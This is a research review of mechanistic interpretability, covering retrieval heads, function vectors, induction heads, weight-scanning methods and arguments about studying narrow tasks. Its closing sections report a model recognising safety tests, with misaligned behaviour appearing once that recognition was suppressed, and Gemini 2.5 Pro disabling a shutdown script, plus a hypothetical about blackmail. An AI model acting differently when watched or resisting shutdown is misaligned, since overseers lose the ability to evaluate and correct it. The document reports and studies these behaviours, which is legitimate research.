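Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, studied what attention does when a model finds, or fails to find, one fact in a long text. They started from the hypothesis that, since induction heads copy whatever followed a repeated token, other heads might copy the text that answers a question.

Their test hides a sentence, the "needle", in a long unrelated text and asks a question that the sentence answers. One needle recommended a sandwich in a San Francisco park when the weather is good. As the model writes its answer, a head gets credit for a token if two things are true: the token it attends to most is in the needle, and the model is writing that same token. If $g_h$ is the set of tokens credited to head $h$ and $k$ is the needle, then

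$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}.$$

Wu and colleagues averaged each head's retrieval score over about 600 tests per model, using three needles, 20 text lengths and ten positions in the text. Between 45% and 73% of heads scored zero, and only 3% to 6% scored above 0.1, their threshold for a retrieval head. Disabling the 50 highest-scoring heads brought every model's performance on new needles below 50%, while disabling random heads did much less harm.

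This score doesn't reliably distinguish retrieval heads from induction heads. While a model recites a needle word for word, an induction head also attends to the token that comes next. On a ten-token needle, it could get credit for every token except perhaps the first and score 0.9. Wu and colleagues acknowledge some similarity between the two kinds of head, but a high score doesn't show that a head's attention depends on what the question asks for.

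Tests on other tasks are better evidence of breadth. In a version of Mistral-7B, disabling retrieval heads lowered scores on questions about recent news articles by up to 23.1%, while disabling random heads had no significant effect. Disabling retrieval heads also made the model much worse at mathematics and general knowledge questions when it wrote out its reasoning, but had little effect when it answered directly. We would expect this if the heads retrieve information from the text, because a model that reasons in writing has to refer back to the question and its own earlier steps.

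Wu and colleagues found such heads in all four model families they tested. The head scores of a base model and its fine-tuned versions had a correlation above 0.8. Between families, where head numbers do not correspond, the correlation was below 0.1.

Later work narrows the claim. According to *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025), the original score can miss heads that find relevant text without copying it exactly, for instance when the model paraphrases. It also cites evidence that heads chosen by copying scores do not generalise well across domains. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026), which tries to improve models by optimising these heads, keeps the original score but treats the cutoff as adjustable.

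### Heads that carry the identity of a task

A model can learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. Given "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", it has to work out that the task is to give opposites before it can answer "slow". In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the heads that pass on this information about the task.

They first found that averaging the whole residual stream over many such prompts, and adding the average to a prompt with no examples, made the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J produce opposites 24.3% of the time. To narrow this down to heads, they took prompts whose answers they had shuffled, so that the examples no longer showed any task. They then set one head $h$ to its average output $\bar a_h$ on proper prompts for the task, and measured how much the right answer's probability rose:

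$$\text{effect}(h) = p(\text{right} \mid \text{shuffled}, h := \bar a_h) - p(\text{right} \mid \text{shuffled}).$$

Each head's score is this effect averaged over many tasks. GPT-J has 448 heads, and the function vector for any task is the sum of the ten highest-scoring heads' average outputs on that task.

To test the vector, they added it to the residual stream about a third of the way through the layers while giving the model a single word with no examples. The table shows accuracy on six tasks, including opposites, French translation and capital cities, and on 34 others.

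| Model | Heads used | No vector | With vector | With vector, 34 other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 10 | 5.5% | 57.5% | 46.1% |
| GPT-NeoX | 50 | 6.7% | 57.1% | – |
| Llama-2-70B | 100 | 8.2% | 83.8% | 74.2% |

These figures include only words that the model gets right when it sees ten examples, so they measure how much of an ability the model already has can be triggered by the vector. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. After 'The word "x", means', GPT-J gave the opposite of x 1.5% of the time without the vector and 55.2% with it.

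Unlike the usual circuit study, the method tests for breadth during the search. A head that matters for only one task gets a low average, so it is unlikely to be selected. But this means the selected heads are broad partly because of how Todd and colleagues chose them. The new prompt formats provide better evidence of breadth.

These may not be the only heads that could perform this role. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks heads by how far their output on a task's prompts departs from their usual output on general text. On a task labelled "language", this method and the original one had only two of ten heads in common. The new method's vectors still transferred the task at least as well, scoring 0.37 against 0.27.

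The mechanism may also be less general than the first results suggested. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025), which chose heads separately for each task, could not get function vectors to trigger tasks in Gemma 3 without examples. In the models where the vectors did work, usually only those taken from the colon before each answer were effective.

### Induction heads

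Elhage and colleagues found induction heads by simplifying the model instead of choosing a task. They removed the feed-forward layers so they could multiply out the weights, and compared models with one and two layers. Only the two-layer models can form induction heads, because an induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer.

To find heads that work together, they compared weight matrices. If $W$ is the OV matrix of an earlier head and $W'$ is the QK matrix of a later one, the composition score is

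$$\text{CS}(W', W) = \frac{\lVert W'W \rVert_F}{\lVert W' \rVert_F \, \lVert W \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is high if the later head reads from directions that the earlier head writes to. In the two-layer model, it was high between previous-token heads and induction heads.

Elhage and colleagues also found induction heads in large models, and in 2022 Olsson and colleagues then linked them to learning from examples in the prompt. So by the time most circuit studies of narrow tasks began, researchers already had a description of induction heads and a simple test for them. This let Wang and colleagues recognise them in the IOI circuit, and Wu and colleagues based their retrieval hypothesis on them. Many narrow studies therefore confirmed that induction heads have a broad role, though none of those studies had discovered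 them.

### Comparing the weights of every head

In principle, researchers could look for cooperating heads in larger models in the same way. Yamagiwa and colleagues argue that the composition score is poorly suited to this, because a few directions with large weights can dominate it. Their alternative, the projection kernel, ignores the size of the weights. In GPT-2 Small, each head writes to a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional stream, and reads its queries, keys and values from three others. The kernel measures the overlap between two such subspaces from the angles $\theta_i$ between them:

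$$\text{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2 \theta_i.$$

If two subspaces share ten directions and are otherwise perpendicular, the kernel is 10. For two random subspaces, the kernel would average 64²/768, or about 5.3.

Yamagiwa and colleagues drew the strongest connections in GPT-2 Small, and several matched what others had found by running the model. S-inhibition heads connect strongly to the queries of name movers. L10H7 also connects strongly to the queries of L11H10, which agrees with the finding that L11H10 attends less to a word once L10H7 has suppressed it.

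They also noticed that L4H7 connects strongly to many earlier and later heads. They then checked its attention and found that it is an identity head, which attends to its own position. Such a head could collect what earlier heads have written and rewrite it where later heads will read it. But the residual stream already carries that information forward, so it is unclear what L4H7 adds. They found similar hubs in BLOOM-560M, but have not shown how much either model depends on them.

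The method needs no prompts, but Yamagiwa and colleagues evaluated it mainly on a narrow task, by how well it picks out heads of the kinds in the IOI circuit. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it averaged 0.395, compared with 0.265 for the composition score. A connection that matters for something else counts as an error on this test, and they recommend evaluating the method on other known circuits as well. Their results cover only models with fewer than a billion parameters, and many newer models share key and value weights between heads, which makes the method harder to apply.

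As with the successor score, a scan works best when researchers already know what pattern to look for.

Researchers can also search through learned features, which are finer units than heads. The sparse autoencoder study of GPT-2 Small recovered copy suppression this way without starting from IOI, but McDougall and colleagues had already described it. Circuit tracing, a newer method, maps how such features influence each other. It usually works on one prompt at a time, and researchers still have to choose the prompts.

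### Looking inside one head

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, suggest that a whole head may be too large a unit. They split each weight matrix into a sum of simple parts,

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top},$$

where each part reads along one direction, writes along another and has a strength $\sigma_i$. They then trained a dial between 0 and 1 for every part in GPT-2 Small, so as to turn down as many as possible while keeping the model's predictions the same. On IOI, about 9% of the parts were enough to match the full model's prediction on 77% of prompts. On the greater-than task, about 5% were kept and the match was only 33%.

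The name mover L9H6 has parts with different functions. One responds positively to names (+3.5 on average) and negatively to words for actions (−4.4). Another responds to names, often more strongly at their first mention. A third responds 20 to 25 times more strongly to the first token of the text than to any other.

The first-token part is the strongest candidate for a general mechanism, because Ahmad and colleagues found similar parts in other heads, such as L10H0. But it may not be a very useful building block, since heads often attend to the first token when they are otherwise inactive. The dials also came from only three tasks (IOI, greater-than and a choice between "he" and "she"), so the choice of prompts still affects which parts stand out. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established what each part causes.

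#### L1H5 without a task

L1H5 in GPT-2 Small is the best example of a head studied closely without starting from a particular task. It attends from "red" to "blue" or "green" and from "cat" to "dog", but never from a word to itself. If no other word in the text belongs to the same category, it attends to the beginning of the text.

Researchers who studied the head found that its attention depends only on which tokens are present, not on their positions, so they could calculate it for the whole vocabulary. To explain why a word does not attend to itself, they split the QK matrix into a symmetric part and a remainder that cannot affect a token's score with itself. The symmetric part gives a token $x$ the score

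$$x^{\top} W_{\text{sym}}\, x = \sum_i \lambda_i (p_i \cdot x)^2$$

with itself, where the $p_i$ are perpendicular directions and the $\lambda_i$ are their strengths. Of the 64 strengths, 33 are negative.

Suppose one direction with strength 1 represents "is a colour", and another with strength −1 represents which colour it is. If "red" is (1, 1) and "blue" is (1, −1), the score of "red" with itself is 1 − 1 = 0, while its score with "blue" is 1 + 1 = 2. When the researchers weakened the negative strengths in the real head, words began to attend to themselves and still attended to other words of the same kind.

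This is a thorough account of where the head attends, but it doesn't cover what the head adds to the residual stream or whether the model needs it. Lan and colleagues had already found the head in their circuits for digits and number words, where it attends from one member of a series to others of the same type. The table therefore lists it under one behaviour.

### Circuits that produced no new general part

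Any estimate of how often narrow tasks lead to general mechanisms also has to count the tasks that did not, such as the one behind the docstring circuit. Python programmers often describe a function in a block of text, called a docstring, that lists its arguments in order, so a model can predict the next argument's name from the function's first line. Participants in a research training programme, supervised by Neel Nanda, chose this task because a four-layer attention-only model could do it and a three-layer one could not.

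With extra arguments added to rule out shortcuts, the model named the right argument 56% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. A circuit of eight heads reached 42%, and adding three more heads raised this to 58%. Most of these heads were familiar kinds, such as previous-token, induction and duplicate token heads. Two were "argument movers", which resemble the name movers in IOI.

Two other heads were more unusual:

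- **L1H4** acts as an induction head in one part of the prompt and roughly as a previous-token head in another. Its behaviour depends at least partly on the current token.
- **L0H4** appears to supply information about position. It gives every token about the same score, so its attention to the first token shrinks as the text gets longer, and a later head can use this to tell recent lines from older ones.

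Nanda had seen something similar to L0H4 in a model without position vectors, so many models may use this mechanism. The study tested neither head on ordinary text. It also found that replacing the output of another head, L2H2, improved the model's answers. The researchers noted that L2H2 resembled the negative heads in IOI but left it for later work, as Lieberum and colleagues had done with the negative components in Chinchilla.

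The table lists the narrow tasks whose circuits have come up so far, leaving out those that researchers traced only as a comparison.

| Task | New part that also works elsewhere |
|---|---|
| IOI | Copy suppression head L10H7 |
| Days of the week | Successor head L9H1 |
| Series of numbers and months | L9H1 again |
| Greater-than | L9H1 again, but not recognised as a successor head |
| Multiple-choice questions | Content gatherers, by resemblance |
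| Coloured objects | None (mostly the same heads as IOI) |
| Docstrings | None so far |
| Acronyms | None so far |

Work on eight tasks led to two well-supported general mechanisms and one possible one. Three of the tasks led to the same head, which is good evidence for that head but lowers the number of separate discoveries. The acronym and IOI circuits also share a head, L9H9, which copies capital letters in the first and is a name mover in the second. But according to Merullo and colleagues, the greater-than and IOI circuits in GPT-2 Small share essentially no heads or behaviours.

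### How the choice of cases affects the count

Six of the ten mechanisms in the first table were first found by studying one behaviour, but this figure depends heavily on which cases are included. Copy suppression and successor heads are there because they prompted the comparison, and most of the others are mechanisms that someone thought worth naming. A circuit that contains only familiar parts is less likely to attract follow-up work, so a list of named mechanisms makes narrow tasks look more productive than they are.

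There is also a bias in the other direction, because "none so far" often means that nobody has looked. L10H7 seemed to deal only with names until McDougall and colleagues tested it on web text, and nobody has tested most heads in the other circuits this way. The letter movers, correct-letter heads and docstring heads could all have broader functions.

Between 2022 and 2024, many researchers studied narrow tasks, often in GPT-2 Small, where the tools were best. Far fewer tried to find mechanisms by reading weights. Studying narrow tasks could therefore have led to more discoveries just because more people tried it, and nobody has kept a record of failed attempts for either approach.

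The result also depends on what counts as the start of a discovery. Researchers first noticed successor heads through days of the week, but established what they were by scanning the weights. They found retrieval heads with a single test, but the idea came from induction heads, and the test was used to score every head. If both are classed as found by scans, the number first found through one behaviour falls from six of ten to four.

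## What are the arguments for and against starting from one behaviour?

Counting past discoveries can't settle whether researchers should keep starting from single behaviours, partly because the count combines two steps. The first is to find a candidate, a head that seems to do something a person can describe. The second is to establish its breadth by showing that the description holds on text, tasks and models that weren't used to find it. For L10H7, the IOI study completed the first step in 2022, and tests on web text and the whole vocabulary completed the second a year later. The usual arguments for narrow tasks are about finding candidates. Some of the usual objections are about breadth, and better testing can meet them, but others are about finding candidates, where later testing doesn't help.

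A very narrow start can still lead to a broad result. In *Understanding Emergent Structure in Large Language Models*, Pavlick (2024) describes how her group recorded what one feed-forward layer added to the residual stream as the model processed a single ordinary prompt about a capital city. They then added the same vector while the model read meaningless strings such as "table mug free China", repeated several times. The right capital rose from roughly tenth place among the predicted words to third, and came first in 21.3% of cases. Similar vectors put the right word first in 53.5% of cases for capitalising a word and 7.8% for the past tense. The group found no sign of this process where many inputs share one answer, as with people and their nationalities, a limit that was not apparent from the first prompt. GPT-2 Medium gets 73% of nationalities right after one example, apparently in some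 other way.

### Why a known answer helps

In his list of 200 open problems, Nanda advises beginners to pick a behaviour that works like an algorithm, has a one-token answer and one natural wrong alternative, and comes up often in training text. The wrong alternative matters most for finding unexpected components, because it lets researchers measure whether each component pushes the model towards the right answer or the wrong one. L10H7 stood out on IOI prompts because it pushed towards the wrong name.

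However, knowing the correct answer to a task doesn't guarantee that researchers will find every part of the model involved. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that measures of task performance can miss negative and backup parts.

A simple task also makes causal tests easier, because a researcher can write a second prompt that differs in one known respect. Such tests can still easily go wrong. In an early version of their study, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with averages over other IOI sentences. Those averages didn't identify the repeated name, but they still showed that some name occurred twice, so ablating the duplicate token heads and induction heads seemed to have little effect. Wang and colleagues could diagnose the problem because IOI sentences are simple enough to list what they have in common. Nobody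 could write such a list for a random sample of web pages, so averages over web text may hide similar errors.

Even people who have lost faith in complete circuits accept part of this argument. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post from late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reviews a year of work with sparse autoencoders. They found the method good for discovering things they had not thought of, but when they already knew what they wanted to study, they did better by building a dataset for it.

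### A collection of circuits

Nanda also called for at least 20 well-understood circuits in language models, when he counted maybe three published examples. He expected a larger collection to reveal principles that apply to many models, as studying the IOI circuit had already done by revealing backup heads and induction heads in an unfamiliar role. Researchers could also use known circuits to test methods that take less work and see what those methods miss.

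The first benefit, unlike the second, requires some part to be general. It also requires someone to compare the circuits, which has proved hard because overlap scores depend so much on the extraction method. About 14 months after the IOI study appeared, Nanda wrote that the search for further circuits was reaching diminishing returns, though he still hoped for a set of at least ten.

Adding to the collection has since become easier. The speaker in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk on using AI agents for this research, reports that general coding agents such as Claude Code will look for a given circuit in a given model on request. The speaker no longer sees running the experiments as the bottleneck. But someone still has to test each part on other text, and there would be more parts to test.

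### Easy tasks and human categories

Wang and colleagues called their own approach "streetlight interpretability", because researchers study behaviours they can already see clearly and prefer those they expect to succeed with. Wang and colleagues suspected that most language model behaviours are unlike IOI and consist of huge numbers of correlations and rules of thumb spread over many components. Sharkey and colleagues raise the same concern about easy tasks, and add that people define the tasks.

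Starting from an easy task does little harm when the goal is to find a candidate. L10H7 suppresses repeated words on web pages, even though researchers first found it using easy sentences. But the successes are a poor basis for estimating how much of a model consists of parts like L10H7. Researchers avoid behaviours that look messy, and those probably involve fewer such parts, so the estimate would probably be too high.

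The concern about human definitions is harder to answer. IOI and the colour puzzle share some heads, and Pavlick concludes from this that a model's building blocks may not match our intuitions, for instance from linguistics, about how a task divides into steps. Her talk also includes a case where a model uses two mechanisms for what people would consider one task. To a person, "What is the capital of China?" is the same question whether or not the text has just given the answer. The model needs its feed-forward layers to answer well when the text has not given the answer, but those layers play no role when it has. An experiment that averaged over both kinds of prompt would describe neither mechanism.

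Researchers also bring in human categories when they name what they find, as with "negative name mover". Sharkey and colleagues criticise treating hypotheses as conclusions. But a label is harmless if researchers treat it as a prediction and test it on other text, as McDougall and colleagues did.

Google DeepMind recommends making predictions about the model's behaviour rather than its internal parts. Suppose a researcher thinks a feature represents the model's awareness that it is being tested. Finding that the feature responds to the right-looking texts and has some causal effect would be weak evidence for this. It would be better evidence if steering the model with a vector made from test-related prompts made it blackmail people more often.

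### A pattern that holds on one dataset

An explanation can also look convincing only because the data are narrow. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied an older Google model that turns a sentence into a vector instead of continuing it. They collected 624,712 sentences from four sources, and for a given neuron they looked at the sentences from each source that activated it most. This is what they saw for neuron 221:

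| Source | What the top sentences have in common |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | They ask what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages | They report a historical event, starting with the date |
| Novels | Somebody takes an object out of a pocket or case |

If the researchers had looked only at the Quora questions, they would have concluded that the neuron detects questions about songs. Neurons had 2.5 different patterns on average across the four sources.

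To check that they were not imagining the patterns, two annotators judged sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were random. Both saw a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets that came from neurons, but in 4 of the 29 random sets. They also saw one in 27 of the 33 sets that came from random directions in BERT's vector space, which would not be expected to mean anything. A pattern among the top examples is therefore poor evidence that a neuron is a meaningful unit.

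Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to the geometry of BERT's embedding space. Sentences from each source occupy their own region, and neighbours within a region tend to be similar. The ten sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours, so they often have something in common.

A direction can also have a meaning in one region and none in another. A word's frequency rose or fell steadily along a neuron's direction for 27.0% of the word-neuron pairs examined on novels, and for 22.7% on the Wikipedia passages. Only 5.9% of pairs changed the same way on both, but that is about twice the share expected by chance, so some meanings do carry over.

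A set of IOI prompts is much narrower than Quora. Circuit researchers have a safeguard that this study lacked, because they intervene on the model instead of only looking at what activates a part of it. But intervening on IOI prompts only shows what a head does on those prompts. Results can vary even among IOI prompts, which an average doesn't show. The standard deviation of the logit difference was about 40%, and Wang and colleagues suspected that the circuit differs slightly between sentence templates.

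Bolukbasi and colleagues advise researchers to use several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) applies this advice to neurons that predict a particular next token, using prompt sets that each draw on at least two collections in the Pile. The researchers acknowledge that the illusion could return if a neuron activates most strongly on only one kind of text.

The advice also applies to copy suppression. Its score of 76.9% comes from OpenWebText alone and could be quite different on computer code or another language.

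### Parts that no task exercises

Wider testing can't help with a part of the model that nobody has noticed. If a head worked only on legal citations, and nobody built a task from them, narrow studies would probably never find it.

Unsupervised methods are the obvious alternative to starting from one behaviour, and they have had some success. Google DeepMind describes a project in which Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando used sparse autoencoders to study why models make up facts. They came across features that seemed to track whether the model knows anything about the person or thing in the text. By steering with these features, they could make a model answer "I don't know" to simple questions, or make up answers when it would normally have said it didn't know. Nobody had built a task to look for such features, but the project still began with a behaviour, though a much broader one than IOI,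 so researchers are not simply choosing between one behaviour and none.

Another option is to change the model. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (leogao, 2025) describes transformers trained to have sparse weights, so that they use few of the possible connections. Their circuits are simple enough to trace down to single neurons, and they are "global rather than datapoint dependent". A circuit that stays the same from one input to the next needs less testing for breadth. But these are new models trained to be readable, and someone would still have to show that ordinary models contain the same parts.

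### Whether parts recur

*Successor Heads* argues that the choice of method depends on whether different models and tasks share common representations. If they do, research on small models and narrow tasks may be the best way to understand large models. If they don't, researchers should put their effort into methods such as automated circuit discovery, which work directly on large models and do not depend on lessons from small ones.

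A narrow task exposes a candidate mechanism just as well even if the mechanism doesn't recur, but then the candidate is of little use elsewhere. Recurring across models is also different from recurring across tasks. A head could appear in many models and do only one job in each, or serve many tasks in GPT-2 Small and exist in no other model. Someone who hopes to learn about a frontier model from indirect object identification (IOI) needs heads that recur across both models and tasks.

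The successor head study gives good evidence that its mechanism recurs across tasks, at least for ordered series. An informal test also applied the map that extracts a token's position in its series to words outside any series, and the map gave 3 for "triangle" and 7 for "week". The evidence for recurrence across models is more mixed. Successor heads appear in several model families, but copy suppression is weaker in larger models, and the IOI mechanism did not carry over to them.

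Researchers need to do some narrow work to find out whether the condition holds, because they have to describe a part in one model before they can look for it in others. The first few narrow studies are therefore worth doing whether or not it holds. The case for the fiftieth depends much more on what the early ones found.

### How positions moved in 2025 and 2026

By late 2025, the debate was more about which single behaviours to study, and when to stop, than about whether to study them. Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team at Google DeepMind had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. The team now starts from a goal that matters for the safety of advanced AI, then picks a "proxy task", a test on today's models that would show progress towards that goal.

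Google DeepMind leaves toy models and GPT-2 Small off its list of good default research settings because researchers can too easily end up studying quirks of these models that won't generalise. The team still thinks great projects on such models are possible, but expects a more convincing reason for doing them. It also lists self-repair among the obstacles to complete reverse-engineering.

A proxy task is still a narrow behaviour, and the team's main example needed little data. Anthropic's tests had found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the model had become better at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic subtracted a vector for this recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

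Researchers who stop once the proxy task works have no reason to trace the parts of the model behind it, which is a drawback for anyone looking for general mechanisms. Google DeepMind also investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that conflicting instructions had confused it. Once the prompt made clear that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so the team had its answer without examining any attention heads.

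The team's members disagree about how much undirected research to do, though they accept that some part of the field should pursue it. They suggest checking after about two weeks whether an exploration has led to anything testable. Lindsey's group has worked with fewer limits. One of its projects began with the question "What is the Assistant?" and went on for a month or two without a clear goal. The group then found a direction in the model's activity that seems to correspond to the assistant persona, and only afterwards turned this finding into objective tests. Google DeepMind concedes that the project might not have succeeded if it had started from such tests.

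*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal post published the same week by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, defends the older goal of understanding networks fully. It argues that knowing the mechanism helps most when several explanations fit the same behaviour, and notes that circuits are becoming simpler and more faithful. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Actionable Interpretability* (2026) instead proposes judging research by the decisions, interventions and improvements it makes possible outside the field. Neither copy suppression nor successor heads seems to have led to such a use so far.

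Advice to students has also changed. Bau Lab's *Finding a Good Research Question*, an undated page for a university course, says that subject-verb agreement and numbers in small transformers are good first targets but no longer novel. It treats generality as a sign of a worthwhile question and warns that reviewers will doubt a circuit that exists only in Pythia-70M. The course also pairs machine learning students with students from other fields, such as law and medicine, who know which behaviours matter in those fields. This changes who picks the task, but the lab still recommends using the smallest open model that shows the behaviour and choosing a project that shows clear internal structure from the start.
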